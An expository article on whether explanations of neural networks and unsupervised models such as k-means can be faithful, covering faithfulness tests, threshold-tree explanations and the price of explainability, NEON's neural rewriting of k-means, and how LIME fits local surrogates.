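# Whether neural networks and unsupervised learning models can be faithfully explained

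## What a faithful explanation is, and how it can be tested

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a score. An explanation of the model is faithful when it correctly describes how the model produced that output. An explanation can be convincing or easy to follow without being faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two examples of why faithfulness matters. A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may use one to find the feature behind an error. If the explanation is wrong about the model, the clinician can misjudge what the diagnosis rests on, and the developer can try to fix a feature that didn't cause the error.

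Faithful explanations are hard to get for neural networks, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow, and for unsupervised models, which learn from data that isn't labeled with correct answers. Some models belong to both groups.

### Neural networks and unsupervised models

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. The input is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of every pixel in an image. Each unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative results with zero. The units' results form a new list, the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input. In symbols, a layer computes h = σ(Wx + b), where x is the incoming list, W the weights, b the constants and σ the simple function. If σ replaces negatives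 with zero, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 turns the inputs (3, 1) into 4 and (1, 3) into 0, because the second sum is −2.

Training sets a network's weights. A program starts with random weights, measures the error in the network's outputs, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats.

Anyone who has a network's weights can redo its whole calculation, but the network is still opaque. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) gives two reasons. A network can have millions of weights, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. Each weight is also just a number reached in training, with no content of its own, whereas a constant in a physicist's equation may stand for a mass or a charge.

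In supervised learning, every training example has a label, and training reduces the difference between the model's output and that label. Unsupervised models are trained on inputs alone. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, distinguishes unsupervised learning by its loss, the quantity that training reduces, which depends only on the input x and the output f(x). Some unsupervised models sort data into groups (clustering), some estimate how likely an input is (density estimation), and some flag rare or unusual points (anomaly detection). An autoencoder is an unsupervised neural network that compresses each input to a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy.

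Without labels, it is less clear what an explanation should explain. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) imagine a supervised model for prostate cancer that predicts the probability of death with and without treatment. A user can ask which facts about the patient drove either probability, or the difference between them. An autoencoder compresses its input into a list of numbers that do not correspond to any quantity the user knows, so the user has no clear way to choose which one to explain. Yet most feature attribution methods, which score each input feature by its contribution, need a single number to explain.

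Crabbé and van der Schaar construct a single number to explain. They take the inner product of the model's output list for the original input, f(x), and its output list for an altered version, f(x̃), which gives g(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩. They then score how much each feature contributes to g. With suitable attribution methods, the scores add up to the squared length of f(x) minus a baseline. But the scores apply to the list as a whole, so they don't explain what an individual entry means.

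Clustering models are also difficult because a "true" cluster is hard to define, as Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024) note in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) notes more generally that unsupervised learning has no obvious measure of success because it has no "teacher". When a model misclassifies a photograph, the error at least alerts someone that the model may be using the wrong features, but a poor grouping of patients may go unnoticed.

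### NIST's four principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, published a widely used vocabulary for all this. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ask four things of an explainable system:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or its process. The reasons need not be good ones.
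- Meaningful: the intended readers understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process. This is faithfulness under another name.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its makers designed it, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

A classifier of bird species illustrates the two ways a system can exceed its knowledge limits. If a user submits a picture of an apple, the query is outside the system's domain, and the classifier should respond that the image contains no bird. If the user submits a blurred photograph of a bird, the query is in the domain, but no species reaches the required confidence. The classifier should then respond that the image contains a bird but is too poor in quality to identify it. A classifier without such checks would return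 a species for the apple, and that answer would be worthless even if someone explained exactly how the classifier computed it.

A more accurate explanation can be less meaningful to its audience. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a neuroscience professor who describes a finding in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and differently again to friends and parents. A tornado warning is an extreme case, because everyone understands it but it contains almost nothing about why the forecasters issued it. The full account would be more accurate but would protect fewer people. NIST takes people's explanations of their own decisions as a baseline, and these are largely unreliable.

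### Convincing, correct and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. If engineers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote, its output will probably sound right, but nothing in that training makes it reflect how the model being explained works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation. If the explanation is plausible but false, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation.

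An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. These patients did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors treated them more aggressively. A faithful explanation of the model has to report that asthma lowers the predicted risk. A doctor asked to grade explanations by how sensible they seem would give this one a low grade, even though it shows why the model should not be used to decide who gets treated first.

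Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was true of the model would not need the explanation. They also rule out tests based on how well users perform. In their invented example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

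Faithfulness also differs from the accuracy of the decision, since a wrong decision can have a true explanation and a correct decision can have a false one. Suppose a model correctly labels a photograph "bird", but the heat map explaining the decision highlights the branches and not the bird. The map is right if the model used the branches, and wrong if it used the bird. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying VXAI* that we cannot tell which is the case by looking at the map.

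### Why faithfulness is a matter of degree

An explanation that is shorter than the model leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose grading faithfulness by degree instead. A method may be faithful enough for some models, tasks or groups of similar inputs and not for others.

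Schuster and Boge describe the same trade-off, starting from the most faithful explanation of a network, which is a complete description that nobody can understand. They borrow a formulation from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who treats the search for an explanation g of a model f as minimising the discrepancy between f and g plus some multiple of the size of g. The multiple depends on the reader, since someone debugging the model will accept a larger g than someone deciding whether to trust one prediction. There is even a proof that complete faithfulness involves a trade-off in complex settings.

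*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact definition, in which attribution scores are faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict how the interventions change the model's output, to within the tolerance, and the model's training must have included such altered inputs or states. The same scores can therefore be faithful at a tolerance of 10% but not at 1%.

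### Readable models and explanations after the fact

The argument about counterexamples depends on the explanation being separate from the model. This is true of post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate procedure applied to an existing model. A self-interpretable model, however, is its own explanation. For example, a person can follow any input through a decision tree with five questions.

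Lipton similarly distinguishes transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may be useful without revealing how it works. He describes three levels of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can step through the entire calculation in reasonable time, decomposability means that every part can be given an intuitive meaning, and algorithmic transparency means that a person can prove things about the training procedure, such as that it always arrives at the same solution.

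Lipton doubts that any type of model is inherently readable. A tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Even a single weight in a linear model can mislead. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk, for example, may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should be verified like any other. Researchers long treated attention, the weighting that a language network gives to each word of its input, as a built-in explanation, until experiments cast doubt on this.

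Explanations can also be local, covering one output or a small set of outputs, or global, covering the whole model. In a logistic regression that scores applicants, the coefficients are a global explanation, and multiplying them by one applicant's data explains that applicant's score locally. Moving between the two is harder for neural networks. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map, a picture of which pixels most affect the output.

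### Four kinds of test

Researchers test faithfulness in four main ways:

- Agreement of outputs: they fit a simpler stand-in to the model and count how often the two give the same answer.
- Intervention: they change or remove something that matters according to the explanation, in the input or inside the network, and see whether the output responds as it should.
- Prediction of behaviour on new inputs: they measure whether the explanation helps an observer foresee what the model will do on inputs the observer has not seen it handle.
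- Comparison with a known answer: they apply the explanation method to a model whose workings they know in advance and check whether it recovers them.

Fidelity, the agreement between an explanation's outputs and the model's, is easy to measure, but two programs can return identical answers by different methods. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows that a high-fidelity explanation may not reflect the model's biases and can lead users to trust a model they should not. For example, if race and postcode are correlated in the data, an explanation that uses postcode can give the same output in nearly every case as a model that uses race.

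Interventions get closer to the model's mechanism but introduce their own errors. Dembinsky and colleagues note that removing a feature may leave the output unchanged when another feature carries the same information, even if the model uses both. An image with a grey square pasted over it may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, so a change in output might reflect the strangeness of the square rather than the importance of what it hides. The training requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids this second problem but excludes most existing models.

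The result of a prediction test depends on which new inputs are chosen. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, discuss a model that judges a hummingbird heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. An observer must then predict whether the model will judge a pea as heavy as a dollar bill. Even an entirely faithful explanation may not help, because the observer does not know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill.

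One way to test an explanation method is to apply it to a network whose mechanism is already known. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns readable programs into transformers, the type of network behind language models, so the true mechanism is known in advance. The weights of compiled networks look unlike those of ordinary ones, and *InterpBench* (2024) narrows the gap with 86 trained transformers that implement known mechanisms. Success on such models is encouraging, but it does not guarantee success on a commercial language model. For natural models, researchers often use mechanisms from earlier published analyses as the standard. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) treats these as references, not as truth, and accepts alternatives that reproduce the model's answers on unseen prompts. Human annotations, such as the region of an image a person would look at, are an even weaker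 "ground truth" because they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and sorted the tests in them into 41 groups, 18 of which are meant to test faithfulness directly (they call it fidelity). No single way of measuring faithfulness is generally accepted.

### Faithful to what, for whom, over which inputs

Some measures rank the same explanations in opposite order, as Shanklin and colleagues prove for three common ones. Such a conflict can arise with a simple classifier, for example one that gives a review a 95% probability of being negative if it contains "terrible" or "awful", and 5% otherwise. Suppose a review contains both words and the explanation picks out only "terrible". The explanation passes a test of sufficiency perfectly, because the probability stays at 95% when every other word is removed. But it completely fails a test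 of comprehensiveness, because deleting "terrible" leaves "awful" in the review and the probability doesn't change.

Other researchers have taken such conflicts as a sign that the measures are unreliable, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement has a different source. The example supports them, because the word is enough for the classifier's verdict even though the verdict does not depend on it. Whoever runs the test has to decide which of these two claims to read the explanation as making, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim, and how to combine the results into one score.

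Whether a model can be faithfully explained depends partly on what the explanation should be faithful to and who will use it. An explanation can be faithful to a single output, to the whole model or, as Schuster and Boge add, to structure in the data. With unsupervised models, the last is easy to confuse with the other two. An analyst who clusters patients usually wants to learn about the patients, but a true statement about the patients in a cluster may be a false account of how the algorithm put them there. How much detail the explanation can leave out depends on who will use it.

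The remaining detail is the range of inputs, which can change the explanation, as credit decisions in the United States show. A lender that refuses an application must state the principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The official guidance allows a lender to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, and the average may cover all applicants or only those who just passed. For example, an applicant might have 40 points for credit history and 50 for income. The main reason for refusal is credit history if all applicants average 60 and 65, but it is income if the lender uses those who just passed and they average 55 and 75. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed comparing applicants with a single approved reference profile, which could yield another reason. The scoring model is the same each time, so an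 auditor cannot check the stated reason without knowing which comparison the lender used.

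## Explaining k-means clusters in two ways

K-means is one of the best-known clustering algorithms and is simple enough to work through by hand. The user chooses a number of clusters, k, and the algorithm looks for k centroids, or cluster centres, that minimise the total squared distance between the data points and their nearest centroids. It usually starts from a guess, then alternates between assigning every point to its nearest centroid and moving each centroid to the mean of its points. Once the centroids stop moving, the model consists of the k centroids and the rule that a point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centroid.

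In a model with two features and centroids at (0, 0) and (4, 2), the squared distance from the point (1, 1) to the first centroid is 1² + 1² = 2, and to the second it is 3² + 1² = 10, so the point belongs to the first cluster. This calculation is easy to follow. With 500 features, though, the same rule adds up 500 squared differences for each centroid, and the only accurate answer to "why is this patient in this cluster?" is that every feature counted a little. Long (2026), in *Capturing clinical heterogeneity*, lists limited interpretability among the possible reasons few clustering studies have changed clinical practice.

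One way to explain k-means clusters is to replace the clustering with a small decision tree that people can read. Another is to keep the clustering and calculate how much each feature contributed to a point's cluster assignment.

### A tree with one leaf per cluster

Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, proposed threshold trees. Each branching point compares one feature with one threshold, such as "age at most 40", and each leaf is a cluster. A tree with k leaves makes k − 1 comparisons, so the explanation for any point involves at most k − 1 features, even if the data have thousands. Some data need all k − 1 features. For example, one point might have zeros everywhere while each of the other k − 1 points has a single 1, each in a different feature. A tree that omits one of those features cannot separate the point with a 1 there from the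 all-zero point.

For the two centroids above, a natural tree has the single cut "first feature at most 2". It puts the point (1, 1) in the first cluster, as before. K-means puts (2.3, 0) in the first cluster, because its squared distances to the two centroids are 5.29 and 6.89, but the tree puts it in the second. The tree makes the opposite mistake with (1.9, 2), which it puts in the first cluster although k-means puts it in the second (the squared distances are 7.61 and 4.41). The k-means boundary is the slanted line on which twice the first feature plus the second equals 5. The tree's boundary is vertical, so the two methods disagree on every point between the lines.

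The tree's faithfulness therefore depends on how the analyst uses it. If the analyst adopts the tree's clusters, the tree is a self-interpretable model and describes its own decisions exactly. If the analyst keeps the k-means clusters and uses the tree only to explain them, the explanation is wrong about the point (2.3, 0).

### The price of explainability

An analyst who adopts the tree gets a somewhat worse clustering. If the centroids stay where they are, (2.3, 0) now adds 6.89 to the total squared distance, instead of 5.29 under k-means. The price of explainability is the total squared distance for the best tree clustering divided by the total for the best unrestricted clustering, in the worst case over all possible data sets. Researchers also use the term for the ratio on one particular data set.

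Dasgupta and colleagues proved the first bounds. With two clusters, the best single cut gives a k-means objective at most four times the optimum, and on some data sets with many features, every cut gives nearly three times the optimum.

Dasgupta and colleagues also showed that the obvious way to build a tree, which is to run k-means and then train an ordinary decision tree to predict the cluster labels, can fail badly. Their counterexample has 500 points near (−2, 0), 500 near (2, 0), and two outliers far above, at (−2, v) and (2, v), which together form the third cluster. Ordinary training first separates the two large groups, because that cut does the most to separate the labels. But the same cut also separates the outliers from each other, and with only three leaves, one outlier has to share a leaf with a large group. The k-means objective then grows without limit as v grows. A horizontal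 cut below the outliers, followed by a vertical cut between the large groups, would have reproduced the three clusters exactly. Their own algorithm chooses, at each step, the cut that separates the fewest points from their centroids.

A tighter bound is known for k-medians, which is like k-means but adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. In *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023), Gupta, Pittu and colleagues proved that the best tree's total distance never exceeds the k-medians optimum by more than a factor of 1 + H(k−1), where H(k−1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k−1). This bound is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 3.08, for five clusters and only about 6.2 for a hundred.

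The bound comes from a very simple algorithm, which repeatedly makes a random cut that separates centroids until each leaf holds one centroid. The sum in the bound arises in the worst case, where a data point is at distance 1 from its own centroid and at a huge distance D from the k − 1 others, each of which lies along a different axis. While j distant centroids remain, the next cut separates the point from its own centroid with a probability of about 1/(jD). The point then ends up with a distant centroid, at distance D instead of 1. The expected extra distance at this stage is therefore about D × 1/(jD) = 1/j, and adding up the stages from j = k − 1 down to 1 gives H(k−1). The hard part of the proof was showing that no other arrangement of centroids is worse. The bound can hardly be improved, because Gupta and colleagues also constructed data sets on which every tree gives a total distance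 nearly ln k times the optimum when k is large.

Mistakes increase the objective more in k-means than in k-medians because k-means squares the distances. Gupta and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, requiring an explainable clustering multiplies the k-means objective by a factor between order k and order k ln ln k. "Order" leaves out constants, so this bound doesn't give a number for five clusters as the k-medians bound does. The gap between the two limits is small, since ln ln k is below 2 even for a thousand clusters. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, March 2026), which presents proofs by an AI research agent, lists removing the ln ln k factor as an unsolved problem.

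Kulkarni also explains why data with a single feature have no price of explainability. The k-means clusters are then intervals, and thresholds halfway between neighbouring centroids reproduce them exactly. The price arises only because k-means boundaries can slant, which is also why it depends on the number of features, d. Gupta and colleagues cite a k-means bound of roughly k to the power 1 − 2/d, up to powers of log k. For two features, this bound grows very slowly with k.

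These results guarantee that a decent tree exists, but the best one is hard to find. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always come within a factor of about ½ ln k of the best tree. However, the agent in Kulkarni's paper showed that, for given centroids, the search only has to consider thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the data, and that an exact search over these is feasible when the number of features or clusters is small and fixed.

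### How well trees do on real data

Worst-case bounds allow for data that nobody would cluster in practice. On two standard data sets, Fleissner, Zarvandi and Ghoshdastidar's *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (first posted in 2024, since revised) reports a k-medians price of explainability of 1.003 for 178 wines in three clusters and 0.985 for 569 breast cancer cases in two. The ratio can fall below 1 because the researchers compared the tree with an estimated clustering, which was not quite optimal. They also cite other researchers' earlier experiments, which found ratios close to 1.

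Their theory explains these low prices. For each pair of clusters, they find the feature that best separates the two centres, relative to the spread of the data along that feature. The pair with the poorest separation determines the data set's "explainability-to-noise ratio". If extreme values are rare enough within each cluster, the amount by which the price exceeds 1 shrinks exponentially as this ratio grows relative to the number of clusters. An algorithm that exploits this structure can do much better than random cuts, even though random cuts have the best worst-case guarantee. On artificial data with ten clean clusters, Fleissner and colleagues measured a price of 1.000 for their method and an average of 1.97 for random cuts.

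Even if a tree's clusters are nearly as compact as the original ones, the tree may not describe the original clusters faithfully. In *SPEX*, Argov and Wagner (2025) used the adjusted Rand index to compare k-means clusters with trees built by an algorithm designed for k-means. The index compares two clusterings by the pairs of points that they put together or keep apart, and corrects for chance, so that identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Agreement was 1.0 on the breast cancer data, 0.78 on measurements of dry beans and 0.77 on iris flowers, but only 0.42 on handwritten digits and 0.16 on newsgroup messages.

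The last two data sets have hundreds of features, all produced by a neural network. Even a perfect tree would therefore give reasons like "feature 212 is at most 0.03", which are faithful in a sense but have little meaning for a reader.

A tree can have a low price but poor agreement with the original clusters, or a high price but good agreement. If a point's squared distances to two centroids are 100 and 101, moving it to the wrong cluster raises its cost by only 1%, so a tree can misplace many such points and keep a price near 1. Fleissner and colleagues note that the data sets behind the k-medians lower bound can be adapted so that a tree places nearly every point correctly and still has a high price, because its few mistakes add so much to the cost. Price is a good measure for a tree that will be used as a clustering, but agreement is more suitable for one meant to explain existing clusters.

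Argov and Wagner also found that ordinary decision-tree training can fail in practice. It did about as well as specialised methods on small data sets, but its agreement with k-means fell to 0.04 on an image data set with 10 clusters and to 0.003 on one with 101.

### What richer trees gain and lose

A tree can follow the k-means boundary more closely if it has more leaves. In the two-centroid example, extra cuts could turn the vertical boundary into a staircase along the slanted line. Makarychev and Shan (2021), in *Explainable k-means. Don't be greedy, plant bigger trees!*, proved that with (1 + δ)k leaves, for instance 110 leaves for 100 clusters, the worst-case k-means factor falls from order k to about the square of log k. But the tree then divides the data into more groups than the analyst asked for, and the explanations get longer.

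Slanted cuts, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, are a more radical change. Argov and Wagner cite a proof that trees with such cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, with no loss in clustering quality. In the example, the single cut "twice the first feature plus the second is at most 5" is enough. With 500 features, though, each cut may use a weighted sum of all 500, which is the kind of calculation the tree was meant to replace.

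Trees can also approximate clusterings from methods other than k-means. K-means fails to separate two interlocking crescents of points, a standard test case, because their centroids capture little of their shape. Kernel and spectral clustering, which use the similarity between individual points, separate them correctly. SPEX, Argov and Wagner's method, can fit a tree to any such clustering because it needs no centroids. It links every pair of points in the same cluster and looks for single-feature cuts that break few of these links relative to the size of the resulting parts. The trees' agreement with spectral clusters was 0.74 on the beans and 0.28 on the handwritten digits.

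### Rewriting k-means as a neural network

The second approach keeps every point in the cluster k-means assigned it to. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) present this method, NEON (short for "neuralization-propagation"), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*. They first rewrite the clustering as a neural network that makes the same assignments, a step they call neuralization. Then they pass the network's output score back to the input features.

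The rewriting needs only school algebra. Call the cluster of interest c and a competing cluster k, with centroids μ_c and μ_k. A point x is nearer to μ_c if the difference

h = ‖x − μ_k‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖²

is positive. Both squared distances contain the term ‖x‖², which cancels when they are multiplied out. What remains is

h = w·x + b, with w = 2(μ_c − μ_k) and b = ‖μ_k‖² − ‖μ_c‖².

This is the weighted sum that a unit of a neural network computes. For the centroids (0, 0) and (4, 2), the weights are w = (−8, −4) and the constant is b = 16 + 4 = 20. At the point (1, 1), h = −8 − 4 + 20 = 8, which is the difference between its squared distances to the centroids, 10 and 2. The point (2.3, 0), which the tree misplaced, has h = 1.6, so it stays in the first cluster.

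With more than two clusters, the network has one such unit for each competing cluster, and a second layer takes the smallest of their values as the score f. If f is positive, the point is nearer to μ_c than to any other centroid. The network requires no training and matches k-means on every input.

The network performs the same arithmetic as k-means in a different order, so it matches k-means in its computation as well as its outputs. The rewriting leaves out how the centroids reached their positions, which depends on all the other data points. NEON can therefore explain why a point was assigned to a cluster given the centroids, but not why the data produced those clusters.

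### Passing the score back to the features

Kauffmann and colleagues divide the score among the features using layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that three of them had helped develop for supervised networks. The method starts at the output and treats the score as an amount of "relevance". It divides this amount among the units in the layer below, then divides each unit's share among the units below that, until it reaches the inputs. At each step in the k-means network, the shares add up to the amount divided, so the features' scores add up to f.

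The first step divides the score among the competing clusters. Competitor k receives the share exp(−βh_k) / Σ exp(−βh_j), where the sum runs over all competitors, so the nearest competitors get the largest shares. β controls how strongly the shares favor the nearest competitors, and Kauffmann and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the average score in the data set.

Adding a third centroid at (0, −4) shows the effect. Its squared distance from the point (1, 1) is 26, so the two competitors have h = 8 and h = 24, and the score is still 8. If the average score is also 8, then β = 1/8. The centroid at (4, 2) receives 88% of the score, or 7.05, and the more distant third centroid receives the other 0.95.

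This is a compromise, because removing the third cluster would not change this point's score. Assigning the whole score to the nearest rival would describe the minimum more literally, but the explanation would then jump whenever a point crossed the line where a different rival becomes the nearest, even though the score does not jump there.

The second step divides each competitor's share among the features. Feature i gets a part proportional to w_i(x_i − m_i), where m is the midpoint between the two centroids. With the original two clusters, the midpoint is (2, 1). The first feature gets −8 × (1 − 2) = 8 and the second gets −4 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the first feature accounts for the entire assignment. In the three-cluster version, the first feature gets 7.05 and the second gets 0.95, because only the second feature distinguishes (0, 0) from (0, −4).

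### The choice of reference point

The midpoint is a reference point: the scores describe how (1, 1) differs from it. Any other reference point r gives each feature the score w_i(x_i − r_i). If r lies on the boundary between the clusters, where h = 0, these scores also add up to exactly 8. But they can be quite different scores:

| Reference point | First feature | Second feature | Left with the constant |
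|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), the midpoint | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (1.8, 1.4), the nearest boundary point | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| (1.5, 2), also on the boundary | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (2.5, 0), also on the boundary | 12 | −4 | 0 |
| (0, 0), all features set to zero | −8 | −4 | 20 |

Depending on the reference point, the second feature is irrelevant, as important as the first, or evidence against the assignment. The boundary is an infinite line, so for any split that adds up to 8, some point on the line produces it. The network matches the model exactly in every row, so a perfect rewriting of the model doesn't determine a single explanation.

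A simple intervention can't show which row is right either. Replacing the first feature of (1, 1) with the midpoint's value, 2, lowers the score from 8 to 0, as the first row predicts. Replacing it with the nearest boundary point's value, 1.8, lowers the score by 6.4, as the second row predicts. Each explanation is correct about changes towards its own reference point. The rows answer different questions, much as the reasons for refusing credit depend on which applicants the lender uses for comparison. The nearest boundary point is used to find the smallest change that would move this point to the other cluster, and the midpoint is used to find which features place it on this side of halfway between the two centroids.

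One reason to prefer the midpoint for k-means is that its scores come directly from the squared distances the method compares. Each feature's score is the difference between its contributions to the two distances. For (1, 1), the first feature scores 9 − 1 = 8 and the second 1 − 1 = 0. Another reason is that the scores stay the same if someone shifts all the values of a feature, for example by converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin, whereas a reference point fixed at zero would give new scores. For two clusters, Kauffmann and colleagues proved that the scores equal the Shapley values computed with the midpoint as the reference, which divide a total among contributors by a rule from game theory. With more clusters, each competitor has its own midpoint, so no single reference point applies to the whole explanation.

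An earlier version of the paper used reference points at zero for some layers. Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledged there that part of the score then goes to the constant, and that features can get negative scores because zero may lie far from the data. The last row of the table is an extreme case, in which both features count against membership even though the point is close to the cluster's centroid.

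No choice of reference point helps with inputs that belong to neither cluster. The point (100, −200) is far from both centroids, with squared distances of 50,000 and 50,020. Its score is 20, higher than the 8 for (1, 1), so k-means puts it in the first cluster and NEON attributes the score to its features. The tree puts it in the second cluster. k-means has no mechanism for detecting inputs beyond its knowledge limits, and neither explanation adds one.

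### Curved clusters and clusters inside networks

Ordinary k-means can only separate two clusters with a straight boundary. Kernel k-means first maps the data into another space, where straight boundaries correspond to curved ones in the original space. NEON replaces the distance from a point to a cluster in this calculation with a soft minimum of the squared distances to representative members of the cluster, so that the closest members count most. Kauffmann and colleagues proved that this distance rises and falls with the one it replaces. The two methods assign points identically if the clusters are equally spread out in the mapped space, and may differ slightly if they aren't.

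The resulting network has four layers. The first takes pairs of points, one from the cluster and one from a rival cluster, and uses the same formula as before to test which of the two is nearer to x. The remaining layers combine the results over the cluster's own members, the rival's members and the rival clusters. Because the first layer compares every member with every rival member, ten representatives per cluster require 100 comparisons for each pair of clusters. Kauffmann and colleagues recommend staying at about that number. The method also discards some relevance when it reaches a comparison with little or no effect on the result, so the features' scores may no longer add up to the full score.

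In deep k-means, a neural network turns the input into a list of activations, and k-means groups those. NEON adds its two layers on top of the network, and the result reproduces the cluster assignments exactly, as in the small example. But NEON then has to propagate the score back through every layer of the original network. This requires further rules with their own settings, so the explanation depends on more choices than before.

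The heat maps can still show evidence that a list of typical members would not. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the earlier version of the paper explained why an image belonged to the cluster for "3". The highlighted areas included two empty patches at the left edge of the digit. Ink there would have turned the 3 into an 8, so its absence was evidence for "3". The network's structure also made it possible to separate the evidence against "5" from the evidence against "8".

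### How Kauffmann and colleagues tested the scores

The main test starts with an empty data point and restores its features one by one, beginning with the one the explanation ranks highest. After each step, the program fills in the missing features with plausible values, or with zeros for network activations, and checks whether the point falls into its cluster. With a good explanation, the point should reach its cluster in few steps. The test gives a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

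Kauffmann and colleagues ran the test on 16 combinations of data and clustering model. NEON scored highest in 14 of them, ahead of methods adapted from those used to explain classifiers. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up the model's sensitivity along a path from a reference point to the input. The margins varied a lot. On one deep clustering of photographs into ten groups, NEON scored 85.8 and the next best method 75.7. On the wine data NEON scored 87.2, but even a random ordering of the features scored 78.4.

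One of the comparison methods ranks features by their squared values, without using the clustering model. It came within 0.1 points of NEON on one data set and slightly beat it on another, which suggests that on some data the test barely distinguishes a faithful ranking from an uninformed one. NEON's other loss was also to this method, on a deep clustering into 1,000 groups, though a different setting for the propagation through the network would have put NEON ahead.

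The test has its own reference point, which is whatever replaces the missing features. In the earlier version of the paper, the program replaced pixels with those of the nearest boundary point and measured how fast the score fell. Two rival methods beat NEON, but as Kauffmann and colleagues pointed out, both used that same boundary point to calculate their explanations. The small example shows why this is an advantage. If a test changes the first feature of (1, 1) to 1.8, the score drops by 6.4, so the explanation "6.4 and 1.6" looks perfect and "8 and 0" looks wrong. A test that used the midpoint's values would reverse this result. The revised version fills in sampled values instead, which removes this particular bias but still requires a choice about what a missing feature should look like.

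The paper's case study on newsgroup messages is weaker evidence. A kernel clustering agreed poorly with the newsgroups where people had posted the messages, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.32. NEON highlighted the words behind some apparent errors. For example, a message about Windows software and one from a sales forum shared a cluster, and the highlighted words in both included "version" and "DOS". Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the index understates how sensible the clusters are. The highlights do make the grouping look reasonable, but this shows only that the explanation is plausible, and a sceptical reader could take the same highlights as a sign that the clustering reacts to a common word.

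This kind of exact rewriting is not possible for some clustering methods, such as DBSCAN, which grows clusters through regions where points lie close together. For these, Kauffmann and colleagues suggest fitting the kernel network to the finished clusters and explaining the fitted network. They prefer it to a generic classifier because it also assigns points to clusters by distance and should need less adjustment. But the fitted network is a surrogate, so it may reach the same clusters through an irrelevant cue that the original method never used, or hide one that the original did use.

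## Simple models fitted to imitate a network, and networks built to be readable

A surrogate can imitate any model, because fitting it takes only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is a popular method of this kind for neural networks and other opaque models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) to explain one prediction at a time, because a model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave simply near a single input.

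### How LIME explains one prediction

Suppose a classifier judges a film review to be positive. LIME explains the judgement in five steps:

1. It describes the review by parts that a person can recognise, in this case words. For a photograph, the parts are patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of words deleted or patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "positive".
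4. It gives each copy a weight, which shrinks with the copy's distance from the original.
5. It picks a small number of words, such as ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence or absence of those words.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. If "superb" has a coefficient of 0.3, its presence adds about 0.3 to the probability among the nearby copies.

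The fit minimises the loss

L = Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z runs over the copies, f(z) is the classifier's output and g(z) is the linear model's. The weight π(z) depends on the distance D between the copy and the original x, and on σ, which sets the width of the neighbourhood. Local fidelity means a low loss. The loss compares the two models' outputs near one input and does not depend on how the classifier calculated its outputs.

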